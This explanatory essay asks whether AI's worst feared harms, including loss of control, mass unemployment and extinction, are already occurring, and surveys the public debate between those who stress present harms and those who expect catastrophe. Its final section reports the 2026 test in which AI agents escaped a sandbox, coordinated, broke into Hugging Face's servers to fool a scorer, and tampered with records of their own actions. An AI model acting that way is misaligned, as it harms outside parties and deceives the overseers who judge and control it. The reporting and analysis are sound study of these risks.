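# Are the worst feared harms of AI already occurring? How expecting a harm relates to when it happens and when it is noticed

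## What does it mean to say that a feared harm is already occurring?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed a human mind, such as writing, recognising faces, planning routes and, increasingly, operating other computers with little supervision. Most of the present worry concerns general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT that people can use for many different tasks. Almost a billion people use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

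Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the fear of thinking machines from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines that might come to dominate humanity, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to philosophers working today. For most of that time, any harm plainly lay in the future. Now Bengio and colleagues report that some risks of advanced AI are "already materialising", while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Whether the worst feared harms are among those that have begun depends partly on the facts and partly on what is meant, because people who say that the worst is "already here" can mean quite different things.

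### The harms people fear most

Five harms recur in research and public statements as the worst that AI could do.

People could cause mass death with weapons they make or aim using AI. General-purpose systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) lists military systems that analyse intelligence for targeting and weapons that navigate on their own.

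Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, so a program that disobeys an order once does not qualify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that such scenarios vary in severity and need not end in extinction, even if nobody can regain control. Systems might actively resist oversight, or people might hand over so many decisions that they can no longer follow or reverse them. Researchers call the second case passive loss of control.

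AI would cause mass unemployment if it automated a large share of office and knowledge work and too few new jobs appeared to replace those lost. Economists disagree about whether enough new jobs would appear.

Loss of political self-government is harder to define. A useful starting point is what Bengio and colleagues call collective autonomy, a group's capacity to form and act on shared beliefs and goals without undue outside influence. Manipulation, large amounts of false content and mass surveillance could each gradually weaken it.

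Extinction is the most extreme of the feared harms. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The later *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, covers economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and lost control as well as possible extinction.

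These harms would become apparent in different ways. A massacre happens at a particular time and place, but if a country's citizens slowly stop governing themselves, there may be no single day on which it happened.

### Harm, hazard, incident and risk

Harm is damage that people, organisations, society or the environment have actually suffered. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds its vocabulary for AI on the difference between damage that has happened and damage that might. An AI incident, as Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define it for the OECD, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be

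- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to any of these but has not yet done so, so near misses count as hazards. For example, it is a hazard if a chatbot gives a stranger working instructions for a poison. It becomes an incident if he uses them and someone falls ill.

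Perset and Aranda also grade incidents by severity. A serious incident involves a death, serious damage to health, or something comparable. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. All five of the worst feared harms would be disasters on this scale, and extinction would exceed its highest grade.

Definitions of AI harm differ on how closely the system must be linked to the damage. Hoffmann, working from records of more than 200 cases, requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. The OECD's definition also covers harm caused "indirectly". This suits the feared harms better, since unemployment or political decay would reach most victims through the choices of employers, parties and officials. But the more steps there are between system and victim, the easier it is to blame AI for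 damage that would have happened anyway.

Gradual harm builds up over many small events, none of which would count as an incident on its own. Hoffmann gives the possible effects of AI companions on human relationships as an example. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates recorded incidents on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic, but states that the scale does not capture diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers. So two of the five feared harms, those to work and to self-government, could be well advanced without any recorded incident being rated catastrophic.

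Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. People use the word loosely in ordinary speech, and Kasirzadeh separates four uses of it: an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expected cost. To illustrate the last, she multiplies a 1% chance that a language model gives incorrect medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000, which gives an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. That figure can be correct even if no patient has been harmed. A risk exists as soon as a harm is possible, so "the risk is already here" can be true before anyone has suffered the harm, when "the harm is already here" would still be false.

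### Three readings of "already occurring"

The claim can mean that harms of the feared kind have already happened on a small scale, either to few people or for a short time. People who read it this way point to particular cases, such as a person killed or a system that kept running after its operators tried to stop it.

On the process reading, a feared harm is already occurring if a chain of events has begun that would end in that harm unless something interrupts it. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is the clearest version of this idea. Smaller disruptions to markets, democratic institutions and public trust build up and interact until society can no longer recover from shocks, and a modest trigger then causes an irreversible collapse. The early part of such a catastrophe could look like a run of ordinary bad news. Most writing about extinction from AI instead assumes what she calls the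 decisive hypothesis, in which catastrophe arrives as an abrupt, large-scale event.

On the present-harms reading, the damage AI does today is the worst harm, and the more spectacular fears distract from it. This is a claim about how harms rank, and it does not depend on predicting that today's harms will grow.

An invented case shows how a harm can occur well before it is noticed. A hospital group uses an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, to reschedule appointments. One afternoon a clerk orders it to stop. Because of a fault, the agent files the order as another appointment and keeps cancelling for three hours, until an engineer cuts off its access, having noticed only that the network is slow. Two patients miss treatment and become ill, and the hospital discovers this a week later. The vendor then repairs the fault in every copy of the agent.

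Here the small-scale reading is true of loss of control, because a system kept running against instructions and people suffered as a result. The process reading is false, because the agent gained nothing from the episode, the fault is gone, and a larger failure is no more likely than before. If those two illnesses were also the worst damage that AI did anywhere that year, the present-harms reading would be false too, since a permanent loss of control over every hospital would be far worse. But suppose the hospital had dismissed its booking clerks, could not run without the agent, and gave it more of the work after each fault because nobody was left who knew how to do it. The same two illnesses would then be part of a process leading toward a larger loss of control.

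### What would support or refute each reading

A single well-documented case can establish the small-scale reading if it shows actual damage, a link to an AI system, and a harm of the right kind. The last condition causes most of the difficulty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing scheme with three degrees of loss of control. Deviation is low in severity and easy to interrupt, bounded loss of control is severe but still possible to interrupt, and strict loss of control is severe and persistent. The hospital incident was a deviation. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether a deviation is a small instance of strict loss of control or a different kind of harm.

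Refuting the small-scale reading is much harder, because it means showing that no such case exists. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists treating missing data as an absence of harm among the common errors in this field. Public incident databases give only a lower bound on what has happened.

Defenders of the process reading need to show a mechanism by which one harm makes the next likelier or larger, with signs that it is at work. A long list of cases is not enough. Rising totals are weak evidence because they may reflect only wider use. If recorded harms rise from 100 to 200 in a year while conversations with AI systems rise from 10 million to 30 million, harms have doubled, but harms per million conversations have fallen from 10 to about 7. Mengesha and colleagues call a trend escalating only if harm per unit of exposure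 (how much people use a system) is rising while exposure rises or holds steady. Even an escalating trend may level off well short of catastrophe. The strongest evidence for the process reading would be damage that persists, so that each new episode starts from a weaker position than the last. Full recovery between episodes would be evidence against it.

Research on loss of control has mostly tested whether AI systems have the abilities and tendencies that such a process would need. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight of these properties, including strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the test setting, and the systems tested date from mid-2025 or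 earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes evidence about component capabilities, not about systems that could cause a full loss of control. Such findings show a hazard by making it credible that loss of control could happen, but they don't show that it is already under way.

The process reading is also hard to refute, for two reasons. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, but she leaves locating them to other work, so a critic cannot show that society is safely below them. Uuk and colleagues also warn that in the most severe loss-of-control scenarios, nobody may be able to detect the incidents or trace them to their cause. A defender who wants the claim to be testable should say in advance what recovery would look like.

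The present-harms reading depends on comparing harms, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* suggests criteria: the type and severity of a harm, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed, and whether it may recur. On severity alone, the reading fails, because nothing AI has done so far is as bad as extinction. Its defenders must therefore also consider probability. Some hold that the feared catastrophes are impossible or nearly so. But with about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction comes to eight million expected deaths. Others reject that arithmetic, either because they consider the probabilities guesswork or because they think people who are certainly suffering have a stronger claim than people who might suffer. Evidence about present damage is relevant to these disputes but cannot settle them. A credible route to a much worse outcome would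 count against the present-harms reading, and so would proof that today's harms are smaller than its defenders believe.

### Four dates in the life of a harm

Asking whether a harm is already occurring means asking whether its start date has passed, which is one of four dates worth distinguishing. Public health has a similar scheme for outbreaks. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a case study from Uganda, describes the "7–1–7" targets, under which health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete the early response within another seven.

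| Date | What it marks | Nearest milestone for an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The first credible public or internal statement that a thing may be doing harm or will do it | None |
| Onset | The day the harm began, whether or not anyone knew | Emergence |
| Recognition | The day a body able to act accepted that the harm was occurring | Detection and notification |
| Response | The day of the first measure that reduced the harm | Early response actions |

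Onset is usually the hardest date to establish, and investigators often have to reconstruct it afterwards. For a disease new to an area, the Ugandan study dates onset from the first symptoms of the first case. For a disease that is always present, it uses the day on which cases rose above their usual level by a preset amount. A fatal accident involving an AI system resembles a new disease because it has a first victim and a date. Lost jobs or weakened judgement resemble a disease that is always present, and nobody can date their onset unless the normal level was measured beforehand.

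*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a study of outbreaks and other health threats in five countries, measures timeliness by subtracting the date of each milestone from the date of the next, such as emergence from detection. This method suits milestones that follow a fixed order, but the four dates of an AI harm can fall in different orders. Two rules reduce the 24 possible orders to eight. Nobody can correctly recognise a harm before its onset, and recognition cannot come before the first warning, because a body that recognises a harm thereby gives a credible warning if no one else has.

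A warning may precede onset by decades. Wiener cautioned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that conflict with human wishes, long before anyone had built a general-purpose AI system. A warning may also come late, when a doctor or an employee connects the damage with its cause only after people have suffered for years. The timing of a response varies even more. In the invented hospital, the engineer ended the harm a week before the hospital knew of it, for a reason unrelated to patients. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 acted on the possibility that their models could help someone build a weapon. If such a safeguard works, it can prevent the harm from ever beginning, so there is no harm to recognise.

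## Who says the worst is already here, and who says it is still to come?

The public argument took its current form in the spring of 2023. That May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Researchers who had spent years documenting discrimination and surveillance replied that the danger had already arrived. The argument intensified again in September 2026, after staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said publicly that AI could kill everyone.

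### Those who point to present harm

In *No need to wait for the future*, a May 2023 comment for the University of Oxford, Mittelstadt and Wachter named bias, misinformation and the environmental impact of computing as dangers that are "real and here now". They doubted that AI was on a path to surpass human intelligence. In June, the editors of *Nature* called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That same month, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the extinction story a diversion tactic used by people who invest heavily in AI companies, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

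In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, sociologist Alex Hanna and computational linguist Emily Bender call wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography (fake sexual images of real people) "the real threat of artificial intelligence". They also list routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, wage theft through software that manages workers, and the often traumatic work of labelling data so that chatbots do not produce abuse. Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in face recognition, also criticises the focus on extinction in her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*. Swoboda and colleagues object that she moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and "structural violence" without distinguishing them.

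Critics had new examples by the autumn of 2026. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, blames "flawed, error-ridden technology" that people are forcing into every part of life. His examples include military targeting and students who no longer do their own thinking. He opens with a false alarm from that spring, reported by CNN. A US military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship, the chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components, and military aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before officials found the error. The boarding never took place, so the episode was a hazard rather than an incident. It supports the claim that AI is already dangerous, but not that it is already causing damage.

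The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, published the same autumn, argues that the worst harm comes from AI that does exactly what people tell it to do. Its main example is military targeting in Gaza. It also calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons and wants governments to nationalise the AI companies. Unlike Hanna and Bender, who regard extinction by AI as a fantasy, The Nation accepts that danger as real but ranks present killing above it.

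### Those who expect catastrophe

Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped collect signatures for the 2023 statement, report in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 professors of AI signed it. The warnings of 2026 came from inside the industry. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at the company, agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making an AI far more capable than any human pursue what people intend. Coxon's own estimate was about 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed with it, according to O'Connell (2026) in *For 10 years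 I've listened to people say AI will kill us*.

None of them claims that human extinction has begun. Coxon comes closest to the process reading, because he describes something already under way when he says that companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The percentages are personal judgements, and there are no past extinctions by AI to check them against. In an older survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance of outcomes such as human extinction, assuming AI reaches human-level intelligence.

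### Those who reject the choice

Some writers think the two sides don't need to compete. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. Brauner and Chan call the choice a false dichotomy. Leigh Phillips argued against fellow writers on the left in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a week before Marcetic's essay appeared. Phillips grants that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing, but reads the fable of the boy who cried wolf as a warning about false alarms in a world where wolves exist.

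In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI may transform society, but over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They think the gravest dangers come from people using AI for their own ends, and include growing inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust. They share many of Hanna and Bender's priorities, but much of the damage they worry about is still to come. Their ranking of these dangers assumes that adoption will stay slow enough for institutions to correct failures as they appear.

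### Certain harms and speculative ones

The *Nature* editors, Mittelstadt and Wachter, and Hanna and Bender all rely on some version of the following argument.

1. AI is certainly harming people now.
2. Catastrophe from AI is speculation.
3. Regulators, researchers and journalists should deal with certain harms before speculative ones.
4. Therefore they should deal with present harms first.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that AI is harming people now, but the size of the harm is less certain. Mittelstadt and Wachter concede that nobody can be sure how large AI's environmental impact is, because the necessary data are not public. Even when a harm certainly exists, a critic needs to know its size to rank it above another.

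Catastrophe from AI was easier to dismiss as speculation in 2023 than it is now. Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers any question with a stock phrase, and their 2025 book *The AI Con* describes AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. Phillips points to an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI left a closed test environment, worked together to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. The incident doesn't make extinction likely, but anyone who argues that the software is too stupid to be dangerous now has to account for it.

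Richard Seymour makes a subtler objection in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He says theories of catastrophe credit AI systems with goals, but a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. In his view, what researchers call its goal is a regularity in its behaviour, which cannot give rise to further goals such as self-preservation. The invented hospital agent shows the limit of this objection, since it kept cancelling appointments without wanting anything. The important question for safety is whether a regularity seen in testing will persist in new and dangerous situations. Seymour grants that treating the systems as if they had goals predicts their behaviour well in tested situations. His objection is stronger against theories that require an AI system to invent new purposes for itself.

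The weakest step is the rule that certain harms take priority over uncertain ones. Emergency departments do not follow this rule. Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that they treat many patients as possible heart attack victims and accept that most of these alarms will be false, because missing a real heart attack is so much worse.

### Severity and irreversibility

Price generalises from such cases that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Since extinction would be about as disastrous as a failure can be, he concludes that even a small chance of it deserves serious attention, and that the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it.

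Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the true figure was closer to 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a stricter comparison with commercial aviation. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year give roughly one accident per 10 million flights, which he treats as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept for the whole species. Hubinger's 10% per decade is a million times higher, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the aviation risk is per flight. Spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's figure is still about 1 in 36,500 per day.

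One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything that someone could imagine leading to a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that it arises only when the probabilities are tiny, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply depends on those estimates, which he admits are imprecise and contested, but he argues that a decision-maker who has to choose has nothing better to use.

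Even if Price is right, he has shown only that people should take the risk seriously, not that they should put it first. Priority also depends on what a given effort can achieve. With eight billion people alive, a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million saves 80 lives in expectation. The same money might pay for an appeals service that stops a welfare agency from ruining families because of a faulty risk score. The service's staff can count the families they help, but nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of extinction or be sure that the programme did not raise it.

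Another reason to pay attention to future harms is that some would be irreversible. Swoboda and colleagues note that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity, we probably get only one chance to respond correctly. A government that has discriminated against people can correct its software and compensate them, but no one can compensate a person whom AI has helped to kill. Irreversibility therefore distinguishes deaths from lost money or lost jobs, whether the deaths come now or later. Extinction differs from other deaths because no survivors would be left to learn from it.

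### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Critics also argue that people should discount AI companies' warnings of extinction because the companies benefit from them. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour applies it to Coxon and Hubinger, since a machine that could end the human race is also worth an enormous investment. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* suggests that insiders warn of danger so that the public will debate how to build AI instead of whether to build it. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly.

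These accusations are in tension. The *Nature* editors thought that fear of an all-powerful machine would weaken the case for regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would protect it from competitors. Both could be true of different rules at different times, but if more regulation and less regulation both count as proof of the same motive, the claim about motive is hard to test.

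A bill that Anthropic has proposed to Congress would let the federal government block an AI model only if the model posed a threat of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that only the Commerce Department could order a company to stop releasing a model, and that companies could pay their own evaluators if this did not affect the evaluators' independence. Anthropic calls these "sensible policies" and says that since June it has been urging federal and state lawmakers to adopt them.

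The proposal excludes many present harms because of their type. Brauner and Chan describe how the Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to accuse families of fraud and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. A case like that could never trigger the power to block a model, even if it caused many billions in damage. Companies that want to avoid being held accountable for discrimination would therefore have reason to support such a law.

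Other evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. Brauner and Chan point out that most signatories of the 2023 statement were academics who did not work for industry. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for the central problem, which would be unusual in marketing. Seymour himself does not doubt that both men believe what they say. Swoboda and colleagues add that companies with dangerous products have usually played down the danger, as tobacco and energy firms did. They also find no evidence that talk of extinction drove investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear.

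A speaker's motive affects only how much to trust them. If a chief executive gains from saying that his company's product is dangerous, the product may still be dangerous, but his word counts for less and the evidence must come from other people.

### Shared causes and shared remedies

Brauner and Chan defend work on both present and future harms by tracing them to the same sources. Engineers do not know how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them properly. For example, one American health system used software to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan expect more powerful systems to also pursue goals that differ from the ones people intended, with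 far worse results.

They propose four remedies:

- democratic oversight of the computing power and data that go into AI;
- independent audits of developers;
- human control over critical decisions, with a ban on very risky uses such as lethal autonomous weapons;
- more money for research into safety and social effects, much of it public.

Audits are the most convincing of these. They have already exposed bias in face recognition, and an auditor could also look for signs that a system is evading control. But the overlap is partial. Swoboda and colleagues, who are mostly sympathetic to worries about extinction, acknowledge that cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A larger gap is that the claim of a shared cause, which works well for accidents, works poorly for harm that people intend. If soldiers use an obedient system to choose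 whom to kill, as in The Nation's example, making the system more obedient will not save anyone.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press responds to this difficulty with two complementary laws, one for catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and another for automated decisions and harms to consumers.

### Does fear of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Almost everyone who gives priority to AI's present harms also says that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from them. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from its supporters' writings. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. The second premise is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI is doing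 today.

They find little support for either. Executives were powerful before anyone worried about extinction, and attention to one danger can raise attention to another. But they accept that some distraction is possible, for example when two dangers call for different technical work. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so readers may want evidence from other sources.

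The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

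Participants then rated whether AI could cause a given harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. If the distraction argument is right, people who have read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between these two groups in points on the rating scale. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

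| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
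| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Concern about immediate harm rose in six of the seven comparisons, though only one of those rises is statistically significant. In the seventh, from Study 2, it fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly misses significance and is the only result that favours the distraction argument. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce this fall. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one of 0.42. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do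 so.

Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion on rating scales, which let people become more concerned about every harm at once. But a ministry's budget is limited, so hiring ten specialists in biological weapons may mean doing without ten in discrimination, even if every official worries about both. The study also used a control group that read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests. And each participant read a handful of headlines once, in 2024, so the results cannot show what months of coverage like that of September 2026 would do.

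*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation an open question. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) describes how distraction could work in institutions. It argues that when people treat risk as a property of an AI model, responsibility passes to the companies and technical experts who test models, and questions about rights and compensation get less attention. It gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example, because much of the coverage focused on rogue agents and little of it on the people who had designed the test. This mechanism is plausible, but two prominent cases cannot show how common it is.

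Data on attention and funding count weakly against the argument that fear of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures from 2023 in which Google searches on AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as that fear spread, and organisations working on those harms continued to receive grants. But interest in AI as a whole was rising at the time, so present harms might have gained even more attention without the competition. In 2025, Narayanan said he had been wrong to accept the distraction argument, both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that influence policy.

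In October 2026 *MIT Technology Review* carried the complaint that lawmakers pass bills against catastrophe and neglect everyday harms. The bills that attract attention in Congress do tend to address catastrophe. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) lists five proposals aimed mainly at catastrophic risk, including a requirement that developers build in a means of shutting down their most advanced systems and a permanent ban on superintelligence. But in mid-September *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of three such bills in the Senate. Two weeks later, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned the cost of AI to electricity customers. That measure addresses a present harm,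 but the outlet called it relatively toothless.

The states have done more. Their lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, though he signed a narrower law on advanced models the following year. These totals make it hard to argue that legislators neglect everyday harms altogether. They don't show whether the laws work, or how many more would have passed if nobody had feared extinction. Finding that out would require comparing similar legislatures that heard different amounts about catastrophe, or tracking how a single regulator spent its time and money as its priorities changed.

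## Have AI systems already acted outside human control?

In 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests by their developers. Nobody had told the systems to do this, and in the best-documented case the developer took more than a week to find out. Whether these events count as loss of control depends on whether the term covers any serious unauthorised act or only a failure that people cannot reverse.

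### What separates a loss of control from an unauthorised act

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. By this definition, an agent that breaks into a company's servers is not a case of lost control if its developer can still find it and shut it down, though the break-in is unauthorised and may be serious.

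A system could actively escape control in this sense only if three conditions hold. First, it must be able to undermine control, which includes working alone for long periods, hiding its behaviour from monitors and surviving attempts to shut it down. Second, it must tend to use these abilities against people's intentions. Third, people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, for example with internet access or permission to run code on important systems.

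Other definitions are looser. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, found that some of them implicitly cover failures already occurring in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. There is also no agreed point at which an incident becomes an emergency, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The strict definition is better for judging the feared harm, because people fear a failure they cannot undo.

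Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated this conclusion in August 2026, but it cited their report and was not a new assessment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment cut off from the internet.

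Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents instead found a way to exchange messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. Most agents never found the shared message board, but of the 533 active on it as the attack grew, over 90% quickly took part.

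The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they did so mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

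OpenAI's technical report gives a slightly different account, in which the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The difference matters for safety because an agent looking for an answer can stop once it has one, while an agent trying to fool the scorer is working against its developer's way of judging it.

Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for other agents. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so, in small trials. Their stated aim was always to deceive the scorer rather than people.

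According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of this within 13 hours. Because the agents damaged an outside organisation, the episode was an incident rather than a hazard. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models.

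The independent investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They spent six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They found no case of Sol lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

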